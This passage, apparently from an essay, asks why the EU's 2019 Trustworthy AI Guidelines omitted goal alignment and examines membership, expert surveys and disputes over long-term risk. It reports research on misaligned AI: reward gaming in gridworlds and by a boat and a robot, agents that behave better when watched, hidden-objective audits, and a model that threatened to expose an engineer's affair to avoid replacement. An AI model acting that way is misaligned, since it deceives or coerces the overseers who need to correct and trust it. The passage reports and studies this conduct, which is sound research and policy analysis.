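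SMIRK shows what such a check could find in a real design. Borg and colleagues describe a future version that retrains itself every night on the day's events. When the system misses a pedestrian, it can learn from the driver's braking. When it brakes for nothing, it can learn only if the driver reports the mistake, for instance by pressing a button. Drivers probably won't do this most of the time, so the nightly training would include many examples of braking too little and few of braking too much, and might push the system towards braking for no reason. The researchers regarded needless braking as the main hazard, because a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. They noticed the need for a feedback button while answering ALTAI's question about detecting unintended behaviour. An auditor who asked what signal the system learns from, and what that signal leaves out, would find this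 need more directly.

The group could have included a question about written goals that was at least as easy to check as its question about users' understanding. Firms would have found it much harder to answer a question about what their systems had learned to pursue.

### What researchers could measure in 2017 and 2018

The best tests of the period used environments small enough for researchers to know the right answer. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published eight of them in *AI Safety Gridworlds* in November 2017, about seven months before the Expert Group first met. Each is a simple video game on a grid of at most ten squares by ten, in which a program called the agent learns from a reward it can see. A second score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the researchers want. In four of the eight games the two scores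 can differ, and the gap between them measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the intended goal.

One game resembles the case of the office robot. The agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. While it stands on one particular square, all the tomatoes look watered to it, but the hidden score counts only those that really are. In another game, a supervisor who is present only half of the time punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut, and the hidden score penalizes the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is there. When tested on these problems, two standard learning algorithms generally earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score.

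This did measure goal alignment, with numbers, but it would not have impressed a committee writing for insurers and hospitals. It tested learning algorithms in games, and a firm could not test its product in those games. It also depended on a hidden score, which the researchers could write because they had invented the world. A hospital has no formula for everything it wants from a diagnostic system. The Expert Group could have borrowed the idea of keeping one measure of success out of the system's training, but that would have checked only some goals in some products.

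### What researchers can measure in 2026

Since then researchers have begun to test large language models for goals that nobody can find by reading the code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal and then had other researchers look for it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, including by exploiting their faults. Marks and his colleagues invented 52 of these faults, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They gave the model documents describing all of them and trained it to exploit most. It then exploited the rest too, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just how to exploit particular faults.

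Four teams had up to three days to find a model's goal, which they had not been told. Three could inspect the model's internal numerical values and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Most outside auditors would have only the fourth team's access unless a law or contract gave them more. The successful teams also had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because the training data contained documents about the faults the model was exploiting.

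Automating the search lowers its cost more than it improves its reliability. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues gave a similar task to an AI agent, which identified the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%.

Some developers now publish tests of this kind with their products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, has a long section assessing its alignment. In one test, the model worked as an assistant in a fictional company and read emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so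 the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office. Still, no comparable results had been published for any commercial system in 2019.

Unlike a battery, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is a weakness of tests like this. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. Some of the good results were therefore due to the model's suspicion that it was being watched, much as the agent in the 2017 game avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was there.

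*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Axel Højmark and colleagues, measures what a model has learned to pursue, which is harder than checking how it behaves. The study was by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI. An ordinary test can't easily show whether a model behaves well because it wants to help or because good behaviour earns reward, since both motives usually lead to the same action. To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. This shows a trend within one run, but it doesn't give auditors a threshold for declaring a model aligned. The method also requires access to earlier versions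 of a model and permission to retrain them, which a customer or regulator would not normally have.

An auditor who finds nothing with any of these methods has only limited evidence that the model has no secret goal. Marks and colleagues knew that their model had one, so they could count the teams that missed it. Nobody knows how many such goals audits of ordinary commercial models have missed.

The newer methods also help little with written goals, the part of the problem the Expert Group could have tackled. An audit for hidden objectives would find nothing wrong with a recommendation system that promotes extremist videos to raise engagement, because the company's documents list engagement as the objective. An auditor would need to compare that objective with a separate measure of what viewers and the public want, which was as feasible in 2019 as it is now.

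## Aversion to speculative risk

Some drafters might not have wanted to discuss wrong goals even if they had a good test for them. The Expert Group argued longest about AGI, and its draft mentioned misaligned goals in the researchers' sense only in a footnote about AGI. A dislike of speculative risks is therefore an obvious explanation for the omission, but that dislike could have three different motives. Drafters may not believe in a risk, may believe in it but find it too uncertain to act on, or may fear that mentioning it will make a serious document look silly, whether or not they believe in it.

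These motives should affect a text differently. Drafters who don't believe a risk is real have no reason to accept even a research budget for it. Those who find it too uncertain will probably accept research and monitoring, but not duties for firms. Those who worry about appearances will accept almost any content if it is worded blandly enough.

### Disbelief

Luciano Floridi, one of the two members who reportedly threatened to withdraw over the long-term passage, had published his view in the 2016 Aeon essay *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* He considered true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody understands human intelligence well enough to know how to build it. He also thought that worrying about it distracts people in rich countries from real evils, and that the danger lies in people misusing digital technology.

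Virginia Dignum, the other member, instead emphasized in her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI systems are artefacts that people design for their own purposes and remain responsible for. This view doesn't imply that AGI is impossible, but a drafter who holds it will look for the cause of a bad outcome in people's decisions, not in a machine's goals.

Disbelief was also common outside the Expert Group. In June 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI and received 161 responses. MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from very capable AI, selected excerpts from some of them for *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, and that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". This argument doesn't apply to the office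 robot that covers its camera, because the robot isn't sentient and operates entirely within its parameters.

Other respondents rejected superintelligence but not goal alignment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. In the same submission, it said that AI in critical settings must work according to values aligned with its users and society, and that nobody yet knew how to build in such values. X, the research lab formerly called Google X, endorsed the problems set out by Amodei and colleagues as the right ones for "safer real-world products". One of its examples was a cleaning robot that covers up messes instead of cleaning them.

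People who didn't believe in superintelligence could therefore still address the problem of AI systems with wrong goals. Disbelief can explain the missing goal alignment requirement only if drafters treated superintelligence and wrong goals as a single subject, as the Expert Group's draft encouraged them to do.

### Expert forecasts in 2016 and 2026

Disbelief was not typical among researchers either. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The paper appeared in a journal in 2018 but had already been public for a year when the Expert Group first met.

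The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Opinions differed widely. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. When the researchers asked another group about the automation of all occupations, which is logically similar, the 50% date was 122 years away.

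The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of such machines would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", a 10% chance that they would be bad, and a 45% chance that they would be good or extremely good. Nearly half (48%) wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Respondents thought a sudden leap unlikely, giving a median 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them. This fits the AAAI's remark about scepticism, though most researchers did not put the danger at zero.

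The figures may overrepresent people with strong views, although Grace and colleagues found only small differences in seniority, citations and origin between those who replied and a sample of those who didn't. A 5% chance based on opinions is also a different kind of number from an engineer's estimate of how often a valve will fail.

Experts in an earlier survey were more pessimistic. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, who put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But some were attending conferences on AGI and the theory of AI, and were probably more willing than most to take the subject seriously.

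Expected dates for high-level machine intelligence have since come much closer. When Grace repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the 50% date moved to 2047, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long given about even odds of AGI by 2028, now little more than a year away. Other researchers expect full automation to take much longer, and one person's forecast isn't directly comparable to a survey median. Still, respondents in 2016 who had studied in North America expected the job of AI researcher to last another 124 years, and few people in the field would say that now.

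### Too uncertain to act on

The clearest official case for setting long-term risk aside without denying it is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House released that October. The council coordinates science policy across the US government. Its technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The reasoning has three steps:

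1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The policies that would be right if the fears are justified are almost exactly the same as those that would be right if they are not.
3. The government can therefore deal with today's security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on the longer term, without settling who is right.

The committee described the claim about timing as a consensus of private-sector experts, but its footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. It supported its caution by citing past predictions that had failed. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

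The argument depends more on the second step, which is sound as long as the list of shared policies is complete. That list should include a check on whether a system's written goal is the intended one, which is useful for a cleaning robot even if superintelligence never arrives, and more useful if it does. The committee had the material to include this, since its report discusses the problems collected by Amodei and colleagues. Seth Baum (2016), who directs the think tank GCRI, had made a similar point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a few days earlier. He observed that some experts wanted to act now on superintelligence while others dismissed the fear as premature, and argued that some measures would serve both sides. Uncertainty about AGI is therefore a poor reason to leave goals out, because it favors measures that are useful either way.

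One could also put off the problem until there was a warning. President Obama told Wired that later generations would be able to see general intelligence coming and deal with it, provided that people thought about benchmarks. When the White House asked researchers what those benchmarks might be, one suggestion was a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Anyone waiting for that robot would have missed alignment failures in much simpler ones, such as a cleaning robot that covers its camera so that it sees no mess.

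Thomas Metzinger, the Expert Group member who defended the long-term passage, rejects the idea that uncertainty justifies waiting. Risk managers usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which is impossible when nobody knows the probability. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, an essay that grew out of a lecture he gave at the European Parliament in October 2017, Metzinger argues that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of great magnitude. His main example is artificial consciousness. Nobody has a good theory of what makes a system conscious or able to suffer, so nobody can say how likely researchers are to create suffering on a vast scale. He therefore wants a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He thinks political institutions are "systematically blind" to such risks and tend to dismiss them as science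 fiction.

People can imagine an incalculable catastrophe for almost any technology, so Metzinger's rule needs a threshold of evidence to determine which risks count.

EU law sets a threshold of evidence for acting on uncertain risks. Under the EU treaties, environmental policy rests on the precautionary principle, and the courts apply it to public health as well. It allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance used it to uphold a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. Scientists suspected, but had not proved, that resistant bacteria could pass from the animals to people. The court added that a ban can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk or on conjecture.

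By 2018 researchers had already seen simple systems pursue wrong goals, such as a boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points, but a sceptic could still reasonably have called a self-improving AGI that loses its values conjecture. The threshold in EU law therefore falls between these two subjects, which the draft Guidelines put in one footnote.

### The European Parliament's robotics resolution

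The best record of European politicians dealing with this subject comes from the two years before the Expert Group began work. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presented a draft of the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). One passage warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, without preparation, this could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation, to be in charge of its destiny and "to ensure the survival of the species".

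In October 2016 members of the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament tabled five amendments to this passage:

| Proposed by | Change | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the whole passage | No |
| Axel Voss | Keep the claim that AI could surpass people; cut everything about control and survival | Yes |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Make the danger depend on a lack of close monitoring "at some future point" | No |
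| Notis Marias | AI could surpass people only "to some degree" | No |
| Mady Delvaux | Replace "a few decades" with a long-term perspective | Yes, in substance |

The committee's text of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's new timing. This left one sentence, which stated that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The full Parliament adopted that sentence unchanged on 16 February 2017.

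None of the five amendments came with a reason, so one has to infer the motives. Uncertainty would explain the new timing. Schaake and her colleagues may have disbelieved the claim or found it embarrassing. But a general fear of sounding like science fiction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the resolution, which still opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague and refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

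Members of the European Parliament dropped the passage explaining why people might need safeguards from *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), but they kept most of the safeguards a worried reader would want. They considered it essential to guarantee that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". They also called for research into long-term risks and for safety evaluations that comply with the precautionary principle before products reach the market. An annexed code for designers recommends kill switches.

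Drafters do roughly this when they find a risk too uncertain or too awkward to describe but still want some protection. The resolution has no provision on goals, but neither did Delvaux's draft.

### Fear for the document's credibility

People rarely write down that they left something out to avoid looking foolish, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Some respondents to the White House came close to recommending such omissions. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that officials should avoid alarming terms when there is no quantifiable risk, and that doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, worried about the field's reputation. It thought exaggerated beliefs about AI lead to disappointment, which could cause a backlash against research.

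The Expert Group had similar reasons to be cautious. Smuha writes that AI ethics was once an obscure subject for "sci-fi loving philosophers" and had only recently reached the mainstream, so its practitioners had newly gained respectability to protect. She also reports that some people found the draft too negative about AI and others found it too optimistic. The group stated in that draft that AI's benefits outweigh its risks overall, and that a lack of trust could hinder its uptake. A document meant to build trust in a technology is an awkward place to discuss how that technology might cause serious harm. Floridi, Dignum and others had likewise warned in their AI4People paper that misplaced concerns could lead a society to use AI too little.

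### A test of selective aversion

The Expert Group does not seem to have avoided speculation in general. It cut its explanations of artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents, along with the footnote on AGI, but it kept autonomous weapons among its critical concerns. The draft warned that these weapons could lead to an "uncontrollable arms race on a historically unprecedented level", which is also speculative.

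The group also kept its reference to "black swans", which the draft defined as events so rare that perhaps nobody has observed one, and whose probability science cannot compute. The group therefore probably did not object to uncertainty as such.

Several countries were already developing autonomous weapons, and Smuha notes that a number of research labs were also trying to build AGI. The difference was that nobody doubted autonomous weapons were possible, whereas people widely disputed whether AGI was. Attention to the weapons also had political backing, because the Parliament had passed a resolution on them in September 2018, which the group cited.

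Disbelief is therefore the most likely motive for the cuts in the Guidelines, which agrees with Smuha's account of the split over AGI. Embarrassment probably played a smaller part, because the final text still names AGI and adds the word "superintelligence". The remark that many people think such things unrealistic did, however, partly protect the group from embarrassment.

Goal alignment could enter a respectable document if it was described plainly, as one sentence in the draft Guidelines shows. In his 2016 submission to the White House, Nick Bostrom asked how to make learning algorithms "behave as intended when the feedback signal becomes sparse". Two years later, the draft Guidelines used almost the same words about present-day systems, without mentioning superintelligence. The group may have taken the phrase from him or from the research he was summarising.

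### How consensus produces silence

Because the Expert Group worked by consensus, a minority of skeptics could get the passage cut. If ten members supported a sentence, three opposed it and 39 were indifferent, the sentence would survive a majority vote. Under consensus, the three opponents could get it removed if they were ready to hold up the whole document.

A large group makes this more likely. If each member independently has a probability *p* of objecting that strongly to a given sentence, the chance that a sentence gets past all 52 members is

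(1 − *p*)⁵²

With *p* at 2%, about 35% of such sentences survive. With *p* at 5%, only about 7% do, even though 19 out of 20 members would have accepted each one. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real members bargain and don't decide independently. When they bargain, they mostly shorten and soften a passage until nobody objects, which is how a section with four explanatory footnotes can become a cautious paragraph.

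Consensus also hides members' reasons for leaving a topic out. One member may think AGI is impossible, another may think it is too uncertain, and a third may fear ridicule. All three can accept a shorter text without explaining why, so the public record contains the omission but no argument for it.

This outcome does not require a consensus rule. Members of the Parliament could vote on their resolution, and they still removed the warning about control. They probably did so in a similar way, because the Parliament's committees usually merge rival amendments into a compromise before voting. One camp wanted to delete the passage and its author was willing to soften it, so it was easy to agree on a single sentence.

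## The make-up of the expert groups

Thomas Metzinger, Luciano Floridi and Virginia Dignum, the three people at the centre of the reported quarrel over long-term risk, all work on the ethics or philosophy of technology, and none is an alignment researcher. This seems to support the simple explanation that goal alignment was left out because AI ethicists crowded AI safety researchers out of the expert groups and then listed the properties that ethicists study. If so, ethicists should have held a large share of the seats, and a group with few ethicists should have written a different list. Safety and ethics must also have been separate fields by 2018, with goal alignment belonging to safety.

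### What safety and ethics researchers study

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and to the problems that Amodei and colleagues collected in 2016. Safety researchers study badly specified objectives, robustness, the supervision of very capable systems and the risk of human extinction, and they tend to suspect the objective when something goes wrong. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use, and they tend to suspect the institutions behind a system when it fails.

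An ethics researcher who visited the office with the camera-covering robot would probably ask where its pictures go, whether the staff agreed to a camera, and what happened to the previous cleaners. These are good questions, but finding out why the floor is still dirty requires reading the robot's reward rule.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Tampering with a system's reward signal came up almost only in the safety papers, and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision almost only in the ethics papers. But there was also a striking overlap, because both fields study how to learn people's values and get systems to follow them.

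The Guidelines answer fairly fully the question of whose values a system should serve, which both fields dealt with. They barely mention faults in the reward, which were mostly a safety subject. This contrast is the best evidence for the simple explanation.

### How wide the gap is

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each ethics and safety paper in their sample on how seriously it dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers as never referring to the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's concerns outright, most of them by ethics researchers.

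The 95.4% is a rough figure. "Disengaged" covers ordinary specialisation as well as deliberate avoidance. A paper on fair lending, for example, has no particular reason to discuss reward tampering. The researchers also checked 272 of the papers by hand. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement), and it rose above 0.6 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

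Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of all pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but not enormous. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so describing the fields as two closed camps seems exaggerated.

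Both studies mostly describe a period after the expert groups' work. The boundary was looser in 2018. *AI safety* (2020), a statistical survey of the literature, treated ethics, fairness and privacy as areas of AI safety, alongside value alignment and reward hacking. The two ethics conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used began only in 2018. The chairs of the first AI, Ethics, and Society conference that year included Francesca Rossi of IBM, who soon joined the Expert Group, and the philosopher Huw Price, who had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn.

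Safety was also much the smaller field. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), leading AI conferences accepted 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers in 2020, or about nine ethics papers for every safety paper. A committee that recruited from both fields in that proportion, and had eight ethicists, would on average have had slightly less than one safety researcher. This understates safety somewhat, since much of that research appeared as preprints and blog posts. But it means that a committee could have had almost no safety researchers without anyone keeping them out. (Safety overtook ethics by 2025, with 1,282 papers.)

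### Who sat in the Expert Group

The best-known count of the Expert Group's members comes from Klöver and Fanta's article for AlgorithmWatch. They found that 23 of the 52 members came from companies, or 26 including lobby associations. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

Readers can check this against the Commission's July 2018 membership page, which the blog dinamic1hc (2018) copied in *europa.eu AI*, including everyone's job title.

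| Members | Klöver and Fanta's count | Job titles in July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 16 |
| Business associations | 3 | 4 |
| Ethicists and philosophers | 4 | 8 |
| Consumer and civil rights groups, trade unions | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 12 | 19 |

Part of the difference comes from changes in membership. Klöver and Fanta mention Airbus, for example, which had nobody on the July 2018 list. The rest depends on how one classifies people. The page describes Tallinn as a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa, but the Guidelines list him under his investment company, so he may well be one of the 23. The table's count of eight ethicists is generous, since it includes a roboticist and a lawyer with "ethics" in their job titles. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* would add a ninth, the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf.

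Companies outnumbered ethicists by two to one on the table's count, and by nearly six to one on Klöver and Fanta's. AlgorithmWatch, which itself had a seat at first, reports that the Commission, not ethicists, picked the 52 members from 500 applications. Nobody seems to have published the names of the rejected applicants, so it is hard to tell whether alignment researchers were rejected or never applied.

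At least some of the ethicists thought they had too little power. The summary above *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, a German newspaper article by two of them, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, raised the question of whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

Only two members, Rossi and Metzinger, seem to have published on goal alignment, even broadly defined. Rossi is the clearer case, having written with colleagues about value alignment, mainly about how a machine can learn people's preferences and stay within ethical limits. Metzinger had written as a philosopher about the values of a superintelligence. No member seems to have worked mainly on misspecified rewards.

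The members included people with technical expertise. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, chaired the IEEE initiative that had published a section on imprecisely specified objectives.

Tallinn is the member who least fits the claim that the expert group excluded people concerned with goal alignment. He co-founded CSER, the Cambridge centre, which announced his membership when the Guidelines came out. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose Asilomar principles include one called "Value Alignment", and was one of the main private funders of research on existential risk. Neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta report what he argued for in the meetings. Klöver and Fanta name only one defender of the long-term section, the ethicist Metzinger. The mathematician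 Olle Häggström (2019), who writes about existential risk, says that he and Metzinger worked together on texts for the Guidelines that the final version left out.

Smuha's remark that the divisions over AGI often did not follow stakeholder groups fits this record. Her wording allows for some exceptions, but she would hardly have described the debate that way if ethicists had formed a bloc against safety concerns.

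### The OECD's group of officials

The OECD's experts were a very different set of people. The OECD's list of participants has 55 members:

- 33 delegates of governments and the European Commission
- 4 representatives of business
- 5 representatives of civil society, trade unions and the IEEE
- 13 invited experts

Only one of the 55 members of the OECD expert group has "ethics" in a job title or affiliation: Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind Ethics & Society. DeepMind researchers had also published the gridworld tests for misaligned goals. Ethicists could not have crowded other experts out of this group, yet the OECD Principles have no entry on goal alignment.

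The OECD's invited experts also included Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI. He was one of the two people who had described the circling boat in 2016, so he was well placed to argue that a simple system can pursue the wrong goal. Either he did not press the point or the other members did not think it belonged in five short principles, but the OECD's list of names doesn't show which.

The OECD group is not a fully independent test, because at least two people, the French computer scientist Nozha Boujemaa and the Polish lawyer Robert Kroplewski, appear on both groups' membership lists. But if ethicists caused the omission in Brussels, a group with almost none of them would probably have pushed back at least a little when it adopted a similar list.

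### Subjects without a specialist

The Expert Group's requirements cover several subjects that had no expert among its members, although the membership explanation assumes that a subject needs one. Privacy is one of the seven requirements, yet Klöver and Fanta report that no academic expert on data protection was a member, which Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC called remarkable. Another requirement names the environment, which no job title on the July 2018 list mentions.

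Robustness is an even better comparison, because it is a safety subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, while none of the papers that seriously try to join the two fields do. The Expert Group made robustness a requirement, though it should have been among the first subjects dropped if the Guidelines had followed the interests of ethicists. Robustness had supporters outside safety research, since carmakers, banks and insurers all have reasons to dislike systems that break.

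However, a single member with a specific subject may be enough to get it included when nobody objects. Klaus Höckner, of an Austrian association for blind and visually impaired people, was a member, and he probably helped to get a passage on accessibility into the Guidelines. The older templates had no such passage.

The GDPR already covered privacy, and a United Nations convention covered accessibility, which one member also cared about. No law covered goal alignment, and its most likely advocates were known for their interest in superintelligence, the subject that other members objected to. On this reading, membership contributed to the omission mainly because no member wanted a rule about the goals of ordinary products, and the number of ethicists mattered little.

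### What industry wanted removed

A rival claim about the group's membership is that companies shaped the text. Metzinger told Times Higher Education that the Guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". Pachl made a similar complaint to Klöver and Fanta, who point out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own employee, by the lobby association DIGITALEUROPE and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

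Companies had enough members in the group to make themselves heard. Pachl says that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, played down the risks of AI. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl worked to get the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to the journalists. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough and praised the diversity of the group.

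What matters for goal alignment is the content of the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger and Bergmann had put four things on their list:

- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
- the automatic identification of people by facial recognition
- AI systems that hide what they are

The four things that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to ban are all things that organisations do with AI. The bans would not have covered the office robot or the recommendation algorithm that promotes extremist videos. Even if Metzinger and Bergmann had won every ban, the requirements would still not have included goal alignment.

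The two disputes also ended differently. The four subjects that industry reportedly resisted stayed in as "critical concerns", without the language of prohibition. The explanation of how a machine might lose its alignment with human values, which academics reportedly resisted, was removed. If companies had been the main opponents of the disputed passages, one would expect the subjects with money at stake to have been cut back further than a footnote about machines that did not exist.

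Industry could have influenced the group through academics. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Floridi and many other experts who advised the EU had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. Such ties are relevant when judging anyone who writes rules for those companies, but they are weak evidence that industry shaped the long-term passage. Floridi had published his disbelief in such scenarios two years before the group met, and his opponents had wealthy supporters too. Tallinn made his money in technology and spent part of it on research into the risks that Floridi dismissed.

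Industry influence is more plausible in the assessment list. Bonefeld-Dahl was one of the members who led the work on it. Companies would have had a reason to resist a question about the reward rule, because answering it would have meant writing down, and perhaps showing an auditor, something they may regard as a trade secret. But there is no report that anyone proposed such a question, so companies probably never had to oppose one.

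A group with fewer company members probably would not have known more about goal alignment either. In 2018 much of the best work on wrong objectives came from DeepMind and OpenAI. The members of the two groups closest to that work were Clark and Harding, who came from these laboratories, and Rossi, who came from IBM. Excluding industry would have removed most of the people who could have explained the problem.

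### What a different group might have written

The *Asilomar AI Principles*, which include value alignment, show that the make-up of a group can matter, since most participants at Asilomar were already interested in the subject. A few knowledgeable members were not enough at the IEEE or the OECD. The IEEE's committee of specialists did not get the subject into its general principles, and the OECD's principles also left it out, even though Clark was in the OECD's expert group.

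One more alignment researcher would probably not have led the Expert Group to add an eighth requirement, but could more easily have changed a question. The group already asked firms whether they monitored if a system was meeting its goals. A researcher who had seen an AI steer a boat in circles to collect points, instead of finishing the race, would have had good reason to also ask how firms could tell, apart from the system's score. Members could have accepted that addition without believing in superintelligence, and it would have been difficult to dismiss as science fiction.

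## Alignment researchers and policy drafting before 2020

The Expert Group published its draft in December 2018 and asked the public for more methods and questions, so people outside the group could have suggested a better question about goals. Perhaps no good one reached it because few people worked on alignment and most of them stayed away from policy. If so, the consultation should contain little from them.

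### The size of the field

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an article on the effective altruism movement's website, gives the best estimate from the time of spending on AI safety. In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, which together spent $1.75 million. Spending across the field rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and the forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million. At the forecast rate of growth, it would have reached about $17 million in 2018, but this is probably too high because several of the main grants were due to end that year. The MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre, part of a fund for AI ethics and governance, which was more than the whole safety field's spending from 2014 to 2017, including the forecast.

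Very few researchers worked on alignment. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Together, these main technical groups were about a quarter the size of the Expert Group, not counting academics with grants.

Even fewer people worked on policy. FHI and the strategy centre it ran with Cambridge formed the only large group. GCRI was much smaller, and several other teams, including one at Yale on the global politics of AI, were made up mostly of people with little or no pay. Strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, while total spending doubled. The article gives no headcount for policy, but a few dozen people worldwide seems a reasonable upper guess.

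These figures cover only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. They leave out computer scientists who worked on verification or control for other reasons, and everyone in near-term AI policy, so more people could have advised the Expert Group on a robot's reward rule than the figures include. But the people who had a name for the problem saw themselves as a community concerned with superintelligence, the subject that divided the Expert Group.

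### The Cambridge submission

The clearest record of what this community offered the drafters is a comment that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published on 26 February 2019. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield praised the draft's requirements, above all robustness and safety. They compared a trustworthy AI system to a bridge, which has to withstand attack and also be safe for its users and the environment. They thought robustness and safety "work best as stand-alone requirements" because a separate field of research studies each one.

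The final Guidelines did not give them what they wanted. The draft that the European Commission published listed robustness and safety as two of its ten requirements, but the final version combines the two into one.

Avin and Belfield then proposed 15 methods that, by their account, the draft did not yet mention. Three of them show how far the submission was from the problem of wrong goals:

- **Formal verification** uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Engineers had proved this for a compiler (software that translates programs into machine code) and for the core of an operating system. Avin and Belfield described the method as proof that a system will "operate as intended", but that holds only if the specification captures the intention. A proof about the office robot could show that it always maximises its reward, which is true of a robot that covers its camera.
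- **Secure hardware** means chips that prevent copying, restrict access or keep records for audits. This would protect the robot's software from thieves and leave the reward rule as it is.
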